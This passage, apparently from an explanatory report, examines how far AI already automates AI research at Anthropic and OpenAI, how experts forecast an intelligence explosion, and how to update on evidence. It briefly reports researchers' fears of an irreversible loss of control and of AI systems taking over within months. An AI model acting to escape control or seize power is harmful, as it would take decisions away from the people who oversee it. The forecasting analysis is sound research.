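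The agents had roughly ten times as many working hours as the two people, assuming the people worked 40-hour weeks. The agents designed every experiment, but humans chose the problem and the scoring. The winning method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so a nearly perfect score didn't mean the agents had solved the practical problem.

Anthropic repeats another test with every model it releases. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

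Because the task stays the same, the models can be compared directly. But Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and that real training didn't speed up by the same factor. The result also looks less dramatic in hours saved. If the original program took 100 hours, Opus 4's version would save about 67 and Mythos Preview's about 98.

METR's RE-Bench, an earlier set of research-engineering problems, compared AI systems with people over different lengths of time. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, the models of the time did better than people for the first two hours and then fell behind. The agents in the shadow evaluations also started well but failed to recover from setbacks.

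Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement directly. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed Claude only what had happened before the detour and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the suggestion with the human's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% a few months later.

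These moments favour the models, because Anthropic picked them for the human's mistakes. On 127 other moments, when the human had made a strong move, the models won only about 20% of the time. With win rates of 64% and 20%, a model would beat the researchers overall only if more than 68% of their decisions were mistakes like these. The rise from 51% to 64% is still a sign of progress if Claude is a fair judge.

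How much these results matter depends on how AI research advances. Anthropic argues that big ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making systems larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, the shadow evaluations test a skill that companies rarely need. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research. But even incremental work needs someone to choose which score to improve and to notice when a better score no longer means a better system.

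### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the index's scale, which Epoch AI designed. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Claude "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

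IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 internal records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude judge assigned the levels.

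A list based on July's records may leave out work that people stopped doing once AI made it unnecessary. It may also include work that is worth doing only because AI does it quickly. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce a class of errors. The engineer in charge thought the fixes would have taken a person four years, and presumably nobody would have spent that long on them without Claude. Counting such work by the time a person would have needed would exaggerate how much faster the company is moving.

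The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate, so outsiders can't tell how reliable the system has to be.

The company also reports that its research organisation now uses 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. This measures how long agents run, and they may spend some of that time on failed attempts. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure doesn't show how many researchers the agents could replace. The number of experiments per researcher has also reached a record, but OpenAI notes that its computing power has grown a lot too. High-level planning is still a minimal share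 of what the agents do.

Naam interprets OpenAI's data on real research tasks as showing no improvement in success rates, and argues that time horizons on such tasks are far shorter than on benchmarks. OpenAI says that success rates generally rose between January and July, at several levels of difficulty. One of its figures does support Naam's claim about time horizons. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention, so agents completed fewer than half of all such tasks unaided, whatever the overall success rate. By contrast, on METR's benchmark tasks, even the strictest count gave GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours.

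This comparison is rough, because people sometimes intervene to save time or change the goal, and the OpenAI data cover several months and more than one model. Researchers also choose what to delegate. The success rate can stay flat as agents improve if researchers hand over harder work, or rise without any improvement if they learn to avoid the tasks that agents do badly.

### Faster tasks and faster progress

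Anthropic reports smaller speedups for research as a whole than for single tasks. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) covers the company's August risk report, in which Anthropic judges that AI makes its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

| What Anthropic measured or judged | Comparison | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a small training program, April 2026 | Code rewritten by Mythos Preview against the starting code | 52 |
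| Code added per engineer per day, spring 2026 | Against 2024 | 8 |
| Output as estimated by 130 research staff, March 2026 | With Mythos Preview against no AI | 4 |
| Pace of research, August 2026 | With AI against without | below 2 |

These figures can all be right at once. Suppose AI speeds up a share $f$ of the original working time by a factor $s$ and leaves the rest as it was. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

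$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If coding took half of the project's time and became eight times faster, the project would go about 1.8 times faster. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would go only twice as fast. Similarly, if the 26% of work that Claude leads, according to the index, took no staff time and nothing else changed, research would go 1.35 times faster.

The work that AI doesn't speed up also becomes a bottleneck. Anthropic says that people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, and that staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue.

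In November, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. METR compared two periods, so its estimate includes the effects of larger budgets and new training methods as well as help from AI. It is therefore compatible with the company's lower figure.

Randomising access to AI tools would separate their effect from everything else. METR ran such a trial in early 2025, randomly deciding whether experienced open-source programmers could use AI on each of their tasks. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Today's agents are much stronger, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the present. The programmers' misjudgement is more relevant, and Anthropic cites METR's research as a reason to think its own staff's fourfold estimate is too high.

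Even that trial measured only how long tasks took. To measure progress, a company could randomly give some research projects its newest model and others an older one for several months, with equal computing budgets. Graders who didn't know which projects had which model would measure what each achieved, such as how much computing it saved in a standard training run. Comparing against an older model is more practical than banning AI, which staff might refuse to accept. Projects would still share code and ideas, which would make the difference between the models look smaller than it is.

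The company would need about 24 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold speed-up, if project results typically varied by a factor of about 1.65 for other reasons. It would need about 95 in each group if they varied by a factor of 2.7. A large company could manage 24 per group, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports such a trial in its account of AI's role in its research.

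### Checking the companies' figures

Most of these numbers come from companies describing themselves, and a Claude model produced the ratings in Anthropic's index.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, on other kinds of digital work, an automated judge ranked AI models in the right order but badly overstated how far ahead the best ones were. If Claude's ratings have a similar bias, the rise since February could be real while the 26% figure is too high.

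METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined an earlier Anthropic risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also criticised the report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating all of it.

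Checking the index would take fairly little work. Outsiders could draw tasks at random, look at the underlying records and rate them without knowing Claude's rating. If all tasks counted equally, about 300 would be enough to estimate the 26% share to within 5 percentage points. The outsiders would need access to confidential work. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give such access to evaluators from several outside organisations, on terms comparable to those of its own staff.

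A shared list of tasks would help outsiders compare companies. Epoch AI has published a first version with more than sixty tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. OpenAI uses this list to sort what its agents do, while Anthropic uses Epoch AI's automation scale with its own list. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic will publish its measures regularly, so outsiders could start checking them early in the series.

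### Whether the speed-up compounds

Suppose a reliable trial found that AI had doubled the pace of research at a company. If the speedup stayed at a factor of two, the company would make as much progress each year as it used to make in two. In a self-sustaining acceleration, the speedup itself would keep growing, and a single measurement can't show whether it is growing.

The rise in Anthropic's index from under 1% to 26% in six months doesn't show it either. The index is a share, so it can't go above 100%, and it can grow because people supervise the same work less closely. Computing budgets were also growing then, so some of Claude's improvement came from extra computing power rather than from AI's help with research.

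A more direct test would give several generations of models the same research problems, the same chips and the same amount of human help. Plotting how much each generation achieves against its capability would show how strongly better AI speeds up research. Researchers could then compare the slope with the 15% threshold in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

Anthropic's training-code task is a small version of this test, but every model starts from the same unimproved code. The task would show whether improvements get harder only if each model started from its predecessor's result. For example, Opus 4 made the code three times as fast, so a model starting from that result would need a further 17-fold gain to match Mythos Preview's final speed. The next model would then have to find savings in code that already ran 52 times as fast as the original.

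Experimenters have built loops in which each round starts from the result of the last. Kirgis and colleagues list two examples, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code, and AIDE², which improves the tools and instructions of an automated research system. Both keep the changes that score better on tests, but neither trains a new model. Kirgis and colleagues also tried a single round, asking Claude Fable 5 to repair their agent software after the pilot runs. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none of the changes seemed to fix the underlying faults.

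Researchers could run the full loop cheaply with small models, training a new one in each round on a fixed set of chips. But some algorithmic gains appear only at large scale, so if progress stopped in a small loop, that wouldn't prove it would stop in a large one. At full scale, each round would cost as much as training a frontier model, and only a few companies could afford enough rounds to see a trend.

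## What experts forecast, and how their forecasts have fared

Until companies run such experiments, anyone who wants a date or a probability has to rely partly on expert judgement. Experts can consider factors that no equation includes, such as whether a method seems nearly exhausted or how governments might react. Some also know unpublished results. The reliability of their forecasts depends on whether they have had a chance to learn from their mistakes.

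### When judgement is reliable

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed in 2009 on two conditions for trusting it. The field must have stable patterns, and the expert must have learned them through long practice with prompt feedback. Weather forecasting meets both conditions. A forecaster who estimates the chance of rain every day can compare 365 forecasts a year with the actual weather, and can check whether it rained on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance.

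AGI can arrive only once, so nobody can practise on earlier cases. A researcher who forecasts it for 2050 will wait 24 years for feedback. Past patterns in AI progress may not hold either, because AI systems are changing how AI research works. Superforecasters were identified mostly by their accuracy on questions that resolved within about a year, and there is little evidence on whether their skill extends to forecasts decades ahead. AI forecasters get regular feedback only on questions about the near future, such as next year's test scores.

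### A panel with a median of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on LEAP, a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders who answer questions every month alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, participants estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, assuming that this happens, the year when it will. The median expert answered 80% and 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. The median superforecaster answered 80% and 2047.

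Multiplying the two answers gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This puts even odds at about 2057, not 2050. These figures are approximate because medians of separate answers don't multiply exactly.

The panel's forecasts for time horizons imply a sudden slowdown. When the survey opened, METR's longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, a doubling about every seven months, but didn't expect 8 hours until 2030. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes 1.2 doublings, so each doubling would take two and a half to three years. The superforecasters expected 3.5 hours by the same date and 8 hours in 2028, or 10 to 20 months per doubling. METR's measurements so far show no such slowdown. Some panellists may have doubted that METR could measure an eight-hour horizon at all.

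A median also doesn't show how unsure the panel is. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's first forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Much of the spread would therefore remain even if the experts settled their disagreements.

### A forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects far faster progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. The group defines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up AI, even if it could have the best human researchers in the world. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI systems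 able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues' biggest piece of evidence was METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI sped up progress 1.7-fold, roughly $2^{0.8}$. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 at the top.

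Some readers with similar worries think the group moved too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter post about the update, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively.

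Yet participants in 16 of the interviews raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Limited compute came up in 11 and limited data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from deciding what to research, and often expected the deciding to be harder for AI. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path through small improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome.

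The proportions are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 14% accepted. They found some invitees by searching for papers about intelligence explosions and others through recommendations, so the sample favours people who already took the subject seriously. One author devised the categories alone, and Anthropic's model Claude sorted the participants' positions on the main disputes.

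The interviewers also asked what evidence would change people's minds. One company researcher pointed to time horizons and guessed that a 40-hour task was about five doublings away. If the report that GPT-6 Astra can finish a 40-hour task is right, AI reached that level in little more than a year, although on different tasks from METR's original ones.

### How much of the disagreement is about words

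Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 arises because the forecasters were asked different questions. LEAP's definition of AGI requires a system that is on sale, costs at most five times as much as human labour, and beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that job's useful non-physical tasks. This is much stricter than matching a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Because the system must succeed in every occupation, the date depends on the last one in which it meets the standard. If an AI system had a 99% chance of meeting the standard in each of 100 occupations, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 37% chance of meeting it in all of them. Success in one job would make success in others more likely, which would reduce this effect but not remove it.

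The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that all white-collar work will be automated before 2028, while LEAP gives about a 20% chance of a similar milestone by 2039. The AI Futures Project's other milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, could arrive years earlier without contradicting LEAP's forecast, because such a system has to master only one occupation.

Some smaller differences remain even there. Half of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear view expected companies to keep models that can do AI research to themselves, and LEAP wouldn't count such a model until it went on sale. LEAP's panellists also have to predict when their colleagues will agree, and they answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic. These differences could plausibly add several years, but they can hardly add more than a decade, so most of this disagreement is about AI itself.

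The wording of a question can shift experts' forecasts by decades. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave even odds that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047. For automating every occupation, the date was 2116, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks.

Forecasts can also be misinterpreted. For an early LEAP report, panellists predicted what share of the panel would later choose each of three scenarios for 2030, but the first version of the report presented those shares as probabilities. Someone certain that progress would land exactly between two scenarios might predict an even split of votes, which the report would have presented as a 50% chance of each. The Forecasting Research Institute revised the report after critics explained the problem.

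Loose terms can also create agreement. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that leading figures in the industry believe the singularity has begun. The article defines the singularity as machines starting to speed up their own evolution, a much weaker claim than infinite growth. Field and colleagues told their participants that an intelligence explosion produces exponential growth, but the time horizons METR measures have grown exponentially since 2019 with people doing most of the research. Their definition also required each round to go faster and the process to sustain itself, but two participants who accepted it may still have imagined very different speeds.

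### The September 2026 paper

The paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including the deep-learning pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that Pachocki, Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz signed in a personal capacity.

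The paper forecasts automation much more firmly than what follows from it. It describes AI systems as on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years, and says some tentative extrapolations put the automation of months-long research projects at mid-2028. It defines an intelligence explosion as compressing years of progress into months or less. The main text claims only that preliminary evidence suggests such an explosion is possible, and gives no probability.

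Its reasons for caution match the obstacles in the growth models:

| What might prevent an explosion | How Chan and colleagues read the evidence |
|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research | Probably not enough, but the data are limited and the models simplified |
| Too little compute for experiments | Mixed |
| Too little training data | Depends on the field, with more difficulty where feedback is slow, as in biology |
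| Tasks that are hard to automate | Fast automation could overcome them in theory, but nobody has data on which tasks they are |
| Slow steps, such as training runs of three months or more | No direct evidence |

The paper's most dramatic figure is that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. This assumes that research returns stay between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and that no other bottleneck appears. Chan and colleagues think productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are likely approaching it.

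Signing such a paper doesn't commit anyone to a date. Three months earlier, Hinton had told Fortune (2026) that AI would probably close the gap with Albert Einstein within the next 20 years, though maybe not in the next few. A person can hold that view and still think governments should prepare for faster progress.

### The record of past forecasts

Long-range predictions about AI have done badly. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like older predictions that had already failed. So a prediction that human-level AI is about twenty years away, from an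 expert or anyone else, is weak evidence about when it will arrive.

Recent forecasts of AI's performance on particular tests have been too low. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters put the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts put it at 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. One such miss proves little, since the tournament had 172 questions and an event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries. But something similar happened in 2026. On 8 May, before the LEAP survey had closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was within half an hour of the experts' and superforecasters'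 medians.

Forecasters may also have underestimated acceleration. In a pilot survey that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, only 8 experts and 10 superforecasters gave forecasts, and they put the chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029 at 8–20%. METR's later estimate of a twofold speed-up covers one company and measures capability rather than effective compute, so it can't directly test that forecast. If the estimate is even roughly right, though, 8% looks low.

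By its own account, the AI Futures Project has made errors in both directions. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027. The team considered that the most likely single year, but their median estimates were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. An intelligence explosion in 2030 would therefore not have refuted their forecast.

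By the end of 2025, progress seemed slower than the *AI 2027* scenario had predicted. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later. In The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, says progress has been "somewhat slower" than in the scenario and moves his own forecast to around 2030. In November 2026 the group reversed this assessment, calculating that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

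Both revisions depended largely on estimates of how much AI speeds up research before full automation. The December model gave later dates in significant part because the group had lowered its estimate. METR then reported signs that the speed-up was already large. If the true figure is at the low end of METR's range, events could again fall behind the scenario, so the record of *AI 2027* will remain unclear until someone measures the speed-up better.

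### Next year's scores and the ceiling

Success with benchmark forecasts doesn't show who understands the ceiling. If one forecaster extends METR's trend since 2023 and another expects the same growth to follow a logistic curve with a ceiling 100 times the present level, their forecasts for next year differ by less than 6%. METR's measurements are far too imprecise to show which of them was right.

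Judging forecasters by their past accuracy may even lead us to trust the wrong ones. While a trend continues, someone who simply extends it will outscore every rival who worries about limits, then miss the plateau completely. Likewise, the panellists who set their benchmark forecasts too low were wrong about speed, but that is weak evidence about whether they are wrong about limits.

The forecasts above are also about when machines will reach a human standard, whether that of a top professional, a research team or Einstein. None of them covers how far past that standard machines could go. There is no date on which anyone could score a forecast about the ceiling, because even a long plateau would not prove that machines had reached it.

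### Changes of mind

Forecasters' revisions are some of the best evidence of what they find convincing. In 2022 Bengio saw no scientific basis for predicting the pace of AI. Four years later he signed a paper forecasting that AI will automate most AI research within a few years. The evidence about pace had changed in between, and now included several years of measurements and companies' reports on their own use of AI.

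Paul Christiano, an influential AI safety researcher, had long expected AI to take off relatively gradually. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September he saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. By November, according to Zvi, he thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls such short timelines outliers even among people who fear AI takeover, most of whom think in terms of a few years.

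These researchers revised their views far more than the LEAP panel did. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The panel last answered before METR's report came out, so its next answers will show whether the report also persuades people outside the AI safety community.

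Large revisions can mean that the new evidence is strong or that the earlier forecast was careless. Eli Lifland moved his median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi reports that Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had given only about a 4% chance to trends accelerating as much as they did. Zvi argues that forecasters should have updated earlier, because the companies had been describing their faster pace for months. His criticism is fair if the companies' accounts were believable, but it was also reasonable to wait for outsiders to check them, because programmers in METR's trial had badly misjudged their own speed-up.

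### Who gains from which forecast

Several participants in Field and colleagues' study attributed the divide between companies and universities to incentives. They said that AI companies benefit from exaggerating to investors what their systems will do, and that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join them, while academic reviewers reward criticism. One PhD student said that raising the idea of an intelligence explosion could get a researcher "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought academics feared for their funding.

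Company staff also have a better reason for their confidence. One recalled seeing systems improve for years while each argument that they would stop proved false. This is evidence about past predictions, although people who lost faith in the work and left are less likely to be there to give the opposing view.

Evaluators have incentives too. METR depends on companies for access, and critics told Mother Jones that this makes it a weaker check on Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. The company then removed the most important evidence from the published report, citing trade secrets. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

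Forecasters' interests don't show which forecast is right, and nobody can simply correct for the bias. A claim of rapid progress attracts both investors and regulators, so it is unclear even whether a company gains by making one. Readers can learn more by asking what evidence a forecast rests on and whether people with the opposite interest can check it.

### Many experts, few sources

A statement with 22 signatures looks like 22 pieces of evidence. How many it is really worth depends on how far the signatories' errors go together. If $n$ forecasters make errors of similar size, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two of them, their average is as accurate as the average of

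$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, the 22 are worth 1.9. A thousand would be worth only 2.0, because adding people can't remove an error that they share.

Nobody has measured this correlation for AI forecasters, but there are reasons to think it is high. Several prominent people revised their forecasts in November after one report, whose key data outsiders can't see. Chan and colleagues rely on Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of their own automation. Two of Chan's co-authors, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, also produced some of the main estimates of research returns. Many of the people most worried about AI takeover know each other well. Sceptics share sources too, drawing much of their case from the same few studies of falling research productivity in other sciences.

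Field and colleagues' participants often expected choosing research to be harder to automate than carrying it out. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested nearly a year later struggled to choose research, and so did the models that METR asked to design evaluations. Opinion, an experiment and a practical trial all pointed to the same weakness, at least in the models of the time, and their agreement is stronger evidence because the methods differed.

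## Weighing the possibilities and updating on evidence

When an experiment, a trial and a survey of opinion agree, a forecaster should become more confident, and probability theory gives a rule for how much. To use the rule, the forecaster has to describe each possible outcome clearly enough that an observer could later tell which one happened, then estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be under each outcome.

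### Four outcomes

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by about 14 points a year. The table uses that rate as a baseline to sort every path the index could take from 2027 to the end of 2029 into one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens to the best score |
|---|---|
| Plateau near present ability | It rises by less than 5 points a year for at least two years, and never by more than 28 |
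| Steady growth | It has no such pause, and never rises by more than 28 points a year |
| Burst that fades | It rises by more than 28 points in some year, but by the end of 2029 it no longer speeds up, apart from the effect of larger budgets |
| Sustained acceleration | It rises by more than 28 points in some year and is still speeding up at the end of 2029, even after allowing for larger budgets |

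The cut-offs are arbitrary, but a forecaster who sets them in advance can't adjust them later to fit the result. Five points correspond to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so the horizon takes more than a year to double in a plateau and about two months at 28 points a year.

A burst can leave AI progress much faster than it is today. Ord considers one such burst plausible, in which progress speeds up and then settles at a high constant rate. The growth spurts that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts if AI can improve only some parts of model training also count as bursts.

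The probabilities of the four outcomes have to come from evidence about causes. For example, Genewein and colleagues argue that progress would stall exactly at the human level only if several obstacles were all insurmountable, which is a reason to give a stall at that level a low probability. Splitting the probability equally would make the result depend on how the outcomes are counted. The two kinds of acceleration would get 50% between them if counted separately, but 33% if counted as one outcome.

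### How evidence moves the weights

Bayes' rule says that new evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it:

$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(N \mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid N)}$$

Here $S$ is sustained acceleration, $N$ is anything else and $E$ is the evidence. The probabilities in the following examples are invented. Suppose a forecaster initially gives sustained acceleration a 50% probability, then sees a result that had a probability of 0.6 under acceleration and 0.5 otherwise. The odds of acceleration rise from 1 to 1.2, so its probability rises to 54.5%.

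Ten independent results of this kind would multiply the odds by $1.2^{10}$, or 6.2, and raise the probability to 86%. But if all ten came from the same data, such as ten articles about one METR report, the forecaster should stay at 54.5%. Ten articles about three separate studies would justify 63%. A single result with a probability of 0.6 under acceleration and 0.06 otherwise would raise the probability to 91%, slightly higher than twelve independent weak results would.

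The same rule works for four outcomes. The forecaster multiplies each outcome's weight by the probability of the evidence given that outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Outcome | Starting weight | Chance of a reported rise above 28 points in 2027 | Weight after seeing it | Chance that the next generation gains even more on the same chips | Weight after seeing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
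| Plateau | 15% | 0.02 | 1% | 0.05 | under 1% |
| Steady growth | 40% | 0.10 | 13% | 0.10 | 3% |
| Burst that fades | 25% | 0.60 | 48% | 0.30 | 31% |
| Sustained acceleration | 20% | 0.60 | 38% | 0.80 | 66% |

In this example, a year of very fast progress nearly rules out a plateau. It doesn't help distinguish a burst from sustained acceleration, because it was equally likely under both. The ratio of their probabilities therefore stays at five to four until the later observation, made with chips held fixed, changes it.

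Forecasters also have to consider how a result was selected for publication. Suppose a good score on a research test has a 60% chance of occurring under acceleration and a 30% chance otherwise. If a company runs one such test and always publishes the score, a good score doubles the odds of acceleration. If it runs ten independent tests and publishes only the best score, that score will be good 99.99% of the time under acceleration and 97% of the time otherwise, so a good score barely changes the odds.

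### Observations that would discriminate best

Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), six months before the 22-author paper on intelligence explosions. The metrics track how far AI has automated AI research and the effects of that automation. They range from test scores and staff surveys to the share of research spending that goes to compute. Chan and colleagues stress that the metrics are most useful together.

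Many of the metrics that companies could report soonest do little to distinguish the four outcomes. As AI takes over research tasks, a company will spend more on compute relative to salaries, whether or not progress then accelerates. The number of researchers is even harder to interpret. It might fall because AI has replaced people, but it could also rise until automation is nearly complete, because the remaining human work becomes more valuable.

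The next table lists indicators that would discriminate better. The waiting times are rough estimates based on what each measurement requires.

| Indicator | Plateau or steady growth | Burst that fades | Sustained acceleration | Earliest useful reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | Slows down or keeps its pace | Speeds up, then stops speeding up | Keeps speeding up with little growth in staff or chips | Months for an estimate, two to three years for a trend |
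| Gain from each round of self-improvement | Small from the start, or steady with rounds of constant length | Shrinks from round to round | Holds up or grows while rounds get shorter | Months with small models, years at full scale |
| Time between generations of models | Stays about the same | Shortens, then stops shortening | Keeps shortening | One reading per generation |
| Parts of AI development that AI improves | Few | Mainly those where checking a result is cheap | Also those where checking is expensive, such as new architectures | Months, from company records |
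| Research by AI alone compared with mixed teams | Mixed teams do much better | AI alone keeps up on some tasks only | AI alone keeps up on almost all tasks | About a year |

The fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed test score is close to the input that Tadepalli found to matter most. Chan and colleagues rate measuring it as fairly feasible, since analysts can start from existing test results and training runs. However, it doesn't show how far capability can grow. The compute needed to score 50% on a test could fall every year while the best achievable score stays at 75%. It also doesn't show whether efficiency improved because of AI researchers, better data or larger training runs, so analysts need figures for staff and total compute too.

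Genewein and colleagues propose "recursive improvement scaling laws", which would predict from the first few rounds of self-improvement when it will plateau and at what level. They want separate measurements for each way AI can improve AI. AI systems can write better code and designs, produce better training data, or divide work among specialised agents and reinvest the resources this saves. A speed-up driven by only one of these would be more likely to fade.

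A simple version of such a law shows both its appeal and its weakness. Suppose the first round adds 10 ECI points and each later round adds a fixed share $q$ of the gain before it. The total gain can then never exceed

$$\frac{10}{1-q}$$

points. If $q$ is 0.8, the total is 50. If it is 0.7, the total is only 33, and if it is 0.9, the total is 100. At $q = 1$ there is no limit. A measurement of $0.8 \pm 0.1$ would be precise by the standards of this field, yet it would leave the height of the plateau uncertain by a factor of three. Nothing guarantees that $q$ stays constant either, since scaling laws have failed before when a curve bent beyond the data.

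The time between generations is useful evidence because, as Ord shows, a minimum time per generation could turn acceleration into steady growth. Outsiders can partly track this time through release dates, but companies may use new models internally for months before releasing them.

The most informative combination would be a large rise in automation without any rise in the pace of progress. This would be unlikely under sustained acceleration, in which automation feeds back into progress. It would fit a plateau or steady growth, in which bottlenecks would keep automation from speeding up progress. A forecaster who saw this combination persist for two or three years should move much of the probability assigned to sustained acceleration to other outcomes.

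### When the evidence arrives

Sustained acceleration may become obvious only when little time is left. Under the growth equation $\dot{A} = kA^p$ with $p$ above 1, capability becomes infinite at a date $t^*$, and its relative growth rate before then is

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \frac{1}{(p-1)(t^*-t)}$$

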